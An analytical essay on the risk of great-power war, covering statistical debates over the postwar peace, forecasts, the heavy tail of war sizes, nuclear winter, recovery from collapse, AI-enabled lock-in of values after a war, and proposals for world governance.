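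Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the top quarter. Large wars began about every 6.2 years up to 1939, and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, when there were five. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories that kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size picked at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as calm as 1940 to 2003. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

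Clauset's 62% is the chance of finding such a calm stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who already suspected that nuclear weapons changed war in 1945 could reasonably ask about the postwar years alone. The chance of five or fewer large wars in those 64 years is roughly 15% at the average rate for the whole period, and roughly 5% at the rate before 1940. Neither figure proves that anything changed, but both make luck seem a less likely explanation than the 62% does.

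His test is also slow to detect a change. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if no large war had begun anywhere after 2003, it would reach significance only a few decades sooner. The rate of large wars roughly halved after 1940, so a real halving could go unconfirmed for two centuries. The test rules out a dramatic change in the world as a whole, but not a moderate one. It also doesn't rule out that great powers became more peaceful while other states became less so, a possibility Clauset raises himself.

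### Replies to the skeptics

Spagat and van Weezel, however, measured battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world in *On the decline of war*, and could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that dividing by population makes violence appear to decline almost automatically. The world had about six times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so a war that killed the same number of soldiers would have a death rate only a sixth as high. He is right if the question is whether states have become less warlike. But if the question is whether a war could end civilization, the share of humanity it kills matters more than the number.

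Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for breaks in the sizes of wars without choosing the dates in advance. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950 whether or not they adjusted for population, and others around the 1830s and 1994. A break around 1950 supports Pinker. But the 1910 and 1950 breaks fall just before and after the World Wars, so they could also mean that forty unusually violent years ended and the sizes of wars returned to normal.

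Braumoeller's data on how often states start conflicts don't fit a steady decline. Apart from jumps during the World Wars, the typical rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). In a review of Braumoeller's book, Spagat found this part fairly convincing but called the case that war sizes have not changed "weak and confused", because Braumoeller failed to find a difference between wars before and after 1945 and then treated them as identical. There have been so few large wars that this result should be expected whether or not war sizes changed.

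### What may have kept the peace

Nuclear deterrence is the most plausible explanation for peace among great powers in particular. Leaders who expect a war to destroy their cities have a very strong reason to avoid it. For example, NATO governments armed Ukraine after Russia invaded it in 2022 but kept their own forces out of the fighting. Deterrence does not prevent every war, since India and Pakistan fought a small one in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons could also make any war that does break out much worse. If deterrence prevented four wars out of five but made the fifth ten times as deadly, it would double the expected number of deaths.

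Trade gives countries something to lose by going to war. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, and several studies link trade to fewer armed disputes. But *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeats one of these studies using only full wars, and no longer finds the effect. Wars are so rare that such an analysis could easily miss a real effect. Still, record levels of trade just before 1914 did not prevent the First World War.

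The evidence that democracies almost never fight each other is much stronger. Fewer than 10% of countries were democracies in 1945, and about half are now. The spread of democracy helps explain why Western Europe is peaceful, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't fight, and it gives little reassurance about China or Russia. Norms and institutions also don't reliably restrain great powers. Conquest has become rare since 1945, but Russia invaded Ukraine despite the norm against it, and the great powers can veto Security Council action.

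All these causes grew stronger at about the same time, so few historical cases can separate their effects. If deterrence was the main cause of the peace, then the peace depends on each side's weapons being able to survive an attack, which AI might make less certain.

### How much was luck

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew towards the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars the pilot was steering by, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He found his way out before the Soviet and American fighters met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation.

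On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed that a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

It is hard to know how close either incident came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. Ten incidents that each had a 5% chance of starting a war would together have had a 40% chance of doing so, but if each had a 1% chance, the total would have been under 10%. Near misses are evidence that peace depended partly on luck, and also that people and procedures often caught mistakes. They are much stronger evidence that deterrence did not eliminate the risk.

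### What forecasters expect

Clare puts the chance of a great-power war at about one in three over roughly 30 years, or about 1.35% a year if the risk is constant. He means a war that kills at least 1,000 soldiers in a year, with at least one of the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. He thinks a third world war is much less likely.

Clare's estimate is a judgment. He started from the historical rate of about 2% a year, allowed for possible causes of peace, and compared the result with other forecasts. In an earlier calculation, he gave a 65% weight to the view that the risk had stayed at 2% and the rest to the view that it had fallen sharply. Because 77 years of peace are more likely if the risk fell, he reduced the 65% to 35%. This gave a 22% chance of a major war by 2050 and 45% by 2100. His later estimate is higher, probably in part because it includes smaller wars.

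The table compares it with other forecasts. Those marked Metaculus come from a website that combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

| War | Forecast | Roughly equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any great-power war (Clare) | One in three over about 30 years | 1.35% |
| United States and China (Metaculus, June 2023) | 17% before 2035 | 1.6% |
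| China and India (Metaculus, June 2023) | 19% before 2035 | 1.8% |
| United States and Russia (Metaculus, June 2023) | 20% before 2050 | 0.8% |
| NATO and Russia (an older survey of 50 experts) | 20% in 20 years | 1.1% |
| A world war with over 10 million deaths (Metaculus, March 2023) | 20% before 2050 | 0.8% |

The Metaculus forecasts predate the American and Chinese summits of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current relations. They also imply a higher risk of war than Clare's estimate. If the two risks involving China were independent, the chance of at least one of those wars before 2035 would be about 33%, which is as high as Clare's figure for thirty years. The combined chance is probably lower, since a tense decade in Asia would raise both risks, but this overlap alone is unlikely to bring the forecasts into line with Clare's estimate. Clare distrusts the expert survey because it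 doesn't identify the experts or explain how it collected their answers.

Another one-in-three estimate, from Founders Pledge, is for a much worse war, on the scale of the Second World War or larger, within 100 years. That is only about 0.4% a year.

At Clare's rate, the chance of a great-power war starting during a ten-year slowdown in AI would be about 13%, and during a two-year pause less than 3%. Some of that risk would exist without the delay, because the war might happen anyway, and a rushed transition could make war more likely. But anyone who proposes a slowdown lasting decades has to expect that a war may interrupt it.

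### Why a few wars are enormous

The median war in Clauset's data killed about 8,000 soldiers, while the average was 334,000. Most of the difference comes from the Second World War, whose 16.6 million battle deaths are more than half the total for all 95 wars. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

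Clauset found that the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit a power law. The chance that a war kills more than *x* soldiers is proportional to *x*^(−0.53), so a war above that threshold has about a 30% chance of growing tenfold, however large it already is. For example, a war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 30% chance of reaching 100,000, and one that has killed 100,000 has the same chance of reaching a million.

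Nobody is sure why wars behave this way. One plausible reason is that escalation leads to more escalation, as allies join and leaders who have lost many soldiers may be afraid to end the war without gains. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that escalation is "incredibly understudied" compared with how wars begin.

The power law gives a rough estimate of the chance of another war as large as the Second World War. About 54% of wars pass 7,000 battle deaths, and about 1.6% of those should reach 16.6 million, which is roughly one war in 114. A new war begins every 1.91 years on average, so a century has about 52, and the chance that at least one is that large is about 37%. Clauset gets 43% because he averages over many possible values of the exponent. The estimate depends heavily on the exponent, and changing it by its margin of error of 0.07 moves the 37% to 23% or 55%.

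This estimate assumes that a war between the United States and China is no more likely to grow than one between two small states, and that nothing changed after 1945. Clare, who gives weight to both sides of that debate, put the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War before 2100 at only about 10%. He put the chance of any great-power war in the same period at 45%, which implies that more than one in five such wars would become that deadly.

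Estimates for still larger wars extrapolate beyond any war on record. Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, but told Nautilus that nobody should treat this as a prediction. Braumoeller's model gives every war at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone, which would mean a 1.5% chance of human extinction over 50 wars. Spagat objects that Braumoeller extends the power law two or three orders of magnitude beyond the data. Clare also thinks 1.5% is too high, because armies would struggle to reach everyone and governments would have strong reasons to stop fighting before then.

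But the historical data could also make future wars look too small. They exclude civilian deaths, which brought the total for the Second World War to about 66 million, and they include many wars fought with cannons and horses. Only two atomic bombs were dropped in the 95 wars, both on a country that had no nuclear weapons. The data are therefore a very poor guide to how far a war between nuclear powers would escalate.

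## How great-power war could change the long-run future

A war between great powers would be terrible even if the world recovered within a generation. It is much harder to say whether such a war would also change the following thousand years, because no past war has ended civilization and we can't observe what would have happened if the other side had won. People who study the question usually begin by imagining a world in which such a war could not happen.

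### War as a risk factor

War is mostly a risk factor, meaning that it makes other catastrophes more likely, whereas an asteroid could destroy humanity's prospects by itself. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than he attributes to asteroids.

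The shares of risk attributed to different factors can add up to more than 100%, because one catastrophe may depend on several of them. If an engineered plague escapes from a wartime laboratory and spreads because vaccines are slow, either peace or faster vaccines might have prevented the catastrophe. Ord also worries that people will misuse the idea of risk factors. Almost anything, including poor schools, is a risk factor to some degree, so people can claim that the work they already favored helps save humanity.

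His estimate is a judgment, but an invented example shows what such a figure means. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three, and existential risk is 12% with a war and 6% without one. The total risk is then 12% × 1/3 + 6% × 2/3, or 8%. Ruling out war would apparently lower it to 6%, removing a quarter of the total.

That calculation assumes war causes the whole difference between 12% and 6%. But the hostility that leads to war could also lead to reckless AI projects and secret germ laboratories. For example, there might be 30 equally likely futures, half hostile and half friendly.

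| | Number of futures | Existential risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with war | 9 | 12.5% |
| Hostile, without war | 6 | 9.5% |
| Friendly, with war | 1 | 7.5% |
| Friendly, without war | 14 | 4.5% |

The averages are the same as before, 12% with war and 6% without. But war itself adds only three points in either kind of future, so preventing all ten wars lowers the total risk from 8% to 7%, a reduction of an eighth instead of a quarter. If the hostility disappeared as well, the risk would fall to 4.5%. Ord's button seems to remove some of both the war and the hostility, since he includes the effects of the threat of war. Preventing a war without improving relations should therefore reduce the risk by less.

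A catastrophe such as a plague or a runaway AI could also start a war. The forum discussion *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if war makes a catastrophe statistically more probable, then a catastrophe also makes war more probable. The association alone therefore doesn't show which caused the other.

80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war this century directly does serious damage to the long-run future. This leaves out most of the indirect effects that Ord counts. The low end starts from five sources of extinction risk (conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and unknown future weapons) at 0.005% each. The high end relies partly on the historical pattern of war sizes. 80,000 Hours then doubles both ends to allow for lasting political change, though the size of that adjustment is little more than a guess. Even the low end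 is one in 2,000, but a fortyfold range is too wide to settle how much effort war deserves compared with other dangers.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the fires were intense enough, they would push soot above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher, and the soot would block sunlight for several years. Crops would then fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

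The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They used a climate model to work out how six wars, each putting between 5 and 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, would affect the main crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the largest war, 4,400 warheads would kill about 360 million people directly, and hunger would kill many times more.

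The famine estimates depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops, but that people could eat some of the grain that now feeds livestock. In their main calculation, each country gives as many people as possible enough food to live on, and everyone else starves. Real governments might save more people by trading or by growing seaweed and other foods that tolerate cold and dim light, but more might starve if armies and rich households took more than their share.

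Critics mostly dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the world seriously. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers replied that the simulation used a suburb with too little to burn and stopped too soon. Two real cases, neither much like a burning city, give some support to each side. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to some scientists' warnings, but smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months.

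The largest scenario also assumes more warheads than the United States and Russia keep ready on their long-range forces, and many of those would be aimed at missile silos in open country. A war that large is possible, especially if arsenals grow, but it is close to the worst case.

Even 5 billion deaths would leave billions of people alive, and Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that scientists know of no way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. Nuclear winter is therefore a strong reason to expect mass death from a nuclear war, but a weaker reason to expect extinction. Ord also thought nuclear risk had risen since his 2020 book, in which he called a great-power war this decade almost unthinkable. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied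 about 45% of the funding for work to reduce nuclear risk, had left the field.

### Whether civilization would recover

A war too small to kill everyone might still destroy the factories, governments and trade that industrial society depends on. If survivors never rebuilt them, most longtermists would count the result as an existential catastrophe.

Past disasters give some reason for optimism about recovery from a great-power war. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but its cities and states survived, and Japan and West Germany were richer by the 1960s than they had been before the Second World War. Survivors of a future war would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including productive crops, libraries, and ruined cities full of refined metal. MacAskill considers recovery likely even after enormous losses, partly for these reasons.

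Wiblin suggested to Ord that a shrunken population might get stuck, because it would have too few researchers and factories to make things like microprocessors. Ord answered that a world of a billion people should be able to reach at least the technology of around 1800, when the population was last that size. It could probably go further, since survivors would know what was possible and have plenty of time. He agreed that a small enough population would get stuck, because ten people could never build an industrial economy.

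The case against recovery depends more on resources and time. Earlier generations used up much of the coal and oil that people could reach with simple tools, so a second industrial revolution might have to rely on charcoal and water power for longer than the first did. Societies invented farming independently in several places, but industrialization began only once, so it is harder to judge how easily it would happen again. But it spread so fast that no other region had time to industrialize independently.

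Outside help would also be scarce. 80,000 Hours notes that the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $150 billion in today's money, a small part of what rebuilding cost. After a much larger war, few rich countries might be left to pay. Survivors might also face fallout and germs released by armies.

Extinction soon after a collapse would require nearly every group of survivors to die out. Suppose only 800,000 people survive, in 80 isolated groups, and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about one in 4,600. But groups facing the same cold or the same disease could die out together. Even a 1% chance of a disaster that killed every group would be much greater than the chance of all 80 dying out independently.

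Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that stories about several disasters at once often sound more likely than they are, because two independent events with a one-in-100 chance each have only a one-in-10,000 chance of both happening. War is a partial exception, because it can cause the second disaster. The 1918 influenza spread through crowded army camps and troopships, and a country losing a war could release a biological weapon that it would never use in peacetime.

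### How war could fix one set of values

The winners of a war often write the rules afterward. American officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament revised and adopted the draft, and no government amended the constitution for the next 75 years. The five countries that took permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 still have them, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place.

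MacAskill's image of molten glass fits these cases, because defeat loosens institutions that had seemed solid, and a few people can reshape them before they harden again. He worries that a future victor could use AI to make the new institutions permanent by solving problems that have brought down earlier regimes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how this could work if AI could do essentially all the intellectual work that people do.

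Past rulers died, and their successors disagreed about what they had wanted. An institution run by AI could instead store a detailed record of its founders' goals, perhaps as AI systems that understood those goals, and consult it when new questions arose. It could keep many copies of the record and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error before the next check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. AI police and soldiers could be built to stay loyal, so the rulers would no longer need the cooperation of people who might rebel.

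Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if nobody outside it was strong enough to overthrow it. Their argument is about what is possible, and it assumes that people learn to make AI reliably pursue chosen goals and that a founder or dominant coalition wants the institution to last permanently.

War could make the victor dominant by eliminating the rivals that would otherwise limit its power and leaving it with a large automated army. A wartime government is also badly suited to write permanent rules, because it has spent years rewarding secrecy and obedience.

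Emergency powers could have a similar effect without a victory. Egypt declared a state of emergency during the 1967 war with Israel and kept it, apart from about 18 months, until 2012. Citizens might accept AI surveillance to catch enemy agents, and their government could then use it to catch everyone who campaigned to end it. Rival states could each entrench themselves this way, leaving the world with several permanent dictatorships instead of one.

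War could also destroy the treaties and inspections that stop one country from racing ahead with AI. The strongest survivor might then gain a dominance that the war itself didn't give it. But one state could also become dominant in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 10% after a war and 5% in peace, and that a dominant state would lock in its values one time in ten. War would then raise the chance of lock-in from 0.5% to 1%. Many arguments about lock-in cite the full risk after a war without subtracting the risk that would exist in peace.

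### What wars have built

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made the European state. Rulers who wanted armies needed taxes and officials to collect them. Many rulers also had to bargain with the people who paid, which helped parliaments and legal rights to develop. States that did this badly tended to disappear, and the number of European states fell from about 200 around 1500 to about 30 by 1990. The theory works less well outside Europe. Miguel Centeno found that Latin American governments in the nineteenth century often paid for wars by borrowing, which left them with debts instead of strong administrations.

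The historian Ian Morris argues more broadly in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that conquest created larger societies, whose rulers suppressed violence among their subjects because peaceful subjects were easier to tax. He estimates that 10–20% of people in Stone Age societies died violently, compared with 1–2% in the twentieth century despite its two world wars. Archaeologists dispute the early figures, and Morris accepts that some wars broke large societies apart and made life more violent. His argument also depends on enough people surviving to benefit from the peace. He does not recommend another world war, since nuclear weapons could destroy the societies that earlier wars built.

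The founding of international institutions is stronger recent evidence that war can be constructive. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. In the early 1950s, France and Germany began to pool their coal and steel to make another war between them materially impossible, and that arrangement grew into the European Union. But governments also created the International Telegraph Union in 1865 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987 without a world war prompting them. The Allied victory in 1945 spread democracy to some countries but left much of Eastern Europe under Soviet rule for more than forty years.

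Peace could also last for a bad reason. If one dictatorship ruled the world and could detect every conspiracy against it, great-power war would be impossible because only one great power would be left. Someone who cared only about preventing war would have to call that a success. Rivalry between great powers gives people somewhere to flee to and examples of other ways to live. It therefore helps protect against a global dictatorship, though it makes other kinds of existential catastrophe more likely.

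MacAskill calls part of this problem the lock-in paradox. To stop any one group from fixing its values forever, societies may have to make some rules very hard to change, such as limits on concentrated power and protections for free debate. Great powers could include such rules in a settlement, but tyrants could also make a treaty in which they promise never to help each other's dissidents.

### Whether anyone can know the direction

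Any large war changes who meets and has children, so within a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. One of them might become a tyrant or invent a cure. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that effects like these leave us with no idea of the total consequences of our actions.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that accidental effects of this kind are not much of a problem. Peace could produce a tyrant as easily as war could, and without evidence favoring either possibility, the two cancel out when we compare expected results. She thinks the serious problem arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. War fits that description well, because it can break up a dictatorship or create one, and it can discredit aggression or teach the survivors to arm faster.

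Anyone persuaded by this argument should be reluctant to say that a particular war would make politics worse in the year 3000. The argument does much less to weaken the case against a war that could cause human extinction, because no one would be left to benefit from better institutions. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this approach and concentrates on the effects it considers clearly bad: mass death, a higher risk of global catastrophe and the hurried development of dangerous technology.

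### Whether the world will end up under one system

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the danger of great-power war is probably temporary. If great powers were always going to threaten each other, avoiding war this century might only postpone the catastrophe. They define a world system of governance as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and helps states cooperate. It could be a world state, or a union of countries so closely connected that war between them is practically impossible.

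They find predictions of such a system in three schools of international relations:

- Realists think that the lack of any authority above states makes them put security first. James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire. Daniel Deudney prefers a federal arrangement in which no single authority could use weapons of mass destruction alone.
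- Constructivists think that ideas such as honor and recognition shape what states do. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations will keep struggling until others recognize them as equals, and that only a world state could guarantee this recognition. He guesses that it will take about 200 years.
- Liberals emphasize trade, institutions and democracy. Each encourages the others, so countries become more closely tied together and have less reason to arm.

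Jebari and Adler argue that this system would reduce most extinction risks. Great powers would stop hiding dangerous weapons programs from each other, and countries could share vaccines instead of hoarding them. Asteroid defense might also become safer, because there would be less risk of the misuse Carl Sagan warned about, in which a device built to push asteroids away from Earth is used to push one towards it.

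The conclusion greatly affects how much the future is worth. With a constant one-in-six risk each century, humanity could expect to last about 600 years. If the risk instead fell to 1% per century after 200 years, humanity would have a 69% chance of reaching the safer period and could expect to last about 7,000 years in all. If it fell to 0.1%, humanity could expect about 70,000 years. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how safe the world becomes, which Jebari and Adler say is hard to predict.

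Thorstad, who doubts that existential risk will fall so far, considered world government and found the benefit too small. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason as the US government to protect everyone. Jebari and Adler reply that this overlooks the main benefit, which comes from ending the rivalry. They are right that a government can stop preparing for war with a neighbor for reasons unrelated to its share of world population.

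But they define the system as one that prevents war and makes cooperation easier, which partly guarantees that it would reduce risk. It is uncertain whether any real institution will meet that definition. They rely on scholars who predict that one will, though many others in the same schools of thought do not. They also don't claim to know which route is correct. If three independent theories each had a 30% chance of being right, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was, but these theories are not independent, because lasting hostility between Washington and Beijing would count against all of them.

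Jebari and Adler's evidence on timing is also weak. World trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but it had already reached about 60% by 2008. The spread of democracy stalled at around the same time. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that strong states use international institutions for their own purposes and that oceans prevent any state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by noting that drones, cyberattacks and nuclear-powered fleets can reach across them. They leave the point about institutions largely to other liberal scholars, although it is more damaging to their argument. Technology, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons, also helps weaker countries resist stronger ones.

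Creating such a system could itself be dangerous, since Burnham's world empire would presumably have to defeat its rivals. Jebari and Adler discuss only extinction, so they say little about a permanent tyranny that keeps everyone alive. Their requirement that states accept the system's authority as legitimate is a weak safeguard, because a dictatorship with good propaganda could meet it. Their argument is a fair reason to doubt that today's rivalry must last forever, but it doesn't show that the rivalry will end soon or safely.

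### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticizes the assumptions behind much of this reasoning. It says that research on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian" approach, which seeks as many happy lives as possible, hopes that technology will improve on human nature, and gives the far future enormous weight. Few people hold all of these views. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction, but also a peaceful and fair society that lasts a billion years without much new technology.

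This objection is strongest against the claims about collapse and lock-in. Nearly everyone agrees that a war that killed all of humanity would be terrible, but people with different values may disagree about whether it would be equally terrible for the survivors' descendants to remain farmers forever. Ord hopes that humanity will reach safety first and then work out its ultimate goals over a long period of reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first deciding what it includes. They would separate the scientific question of what could cause mass death or extinction from the moral question of which futures are good.

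Cremer and Kemp also reject the sharp distinction between existential risks and risk factors. They argue that researchers cannot know which disasters would permanently change history, since economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead. Scenarios with little evidence can also get more attention than well-studied ones, because nobody can rule them out. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much an event raises the chance of extinction, given the weaknesses of the society it hits. Ord already asks a similar question with his button, and he uses it to argue that people who worry about asteroids should have more respect for work on war. The criticism applies better to his figure of one-tenth, which other researchers cannot reproduce.

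Cremer and Kemp's most practical concern is that the remedies could be worse than the risks. Bostrom has argued that the world might need extremely thorough surveillance to stop someone from using an easily made weapon of mass destruction, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian government could take over such a system. They want larger and more varied groups of citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking. This is especially hard when decisions about war and weapons are made in secret. Eisenhower, for example, considered preventive war in a private letter in 1953, so the people such a war would have affected could not respond.
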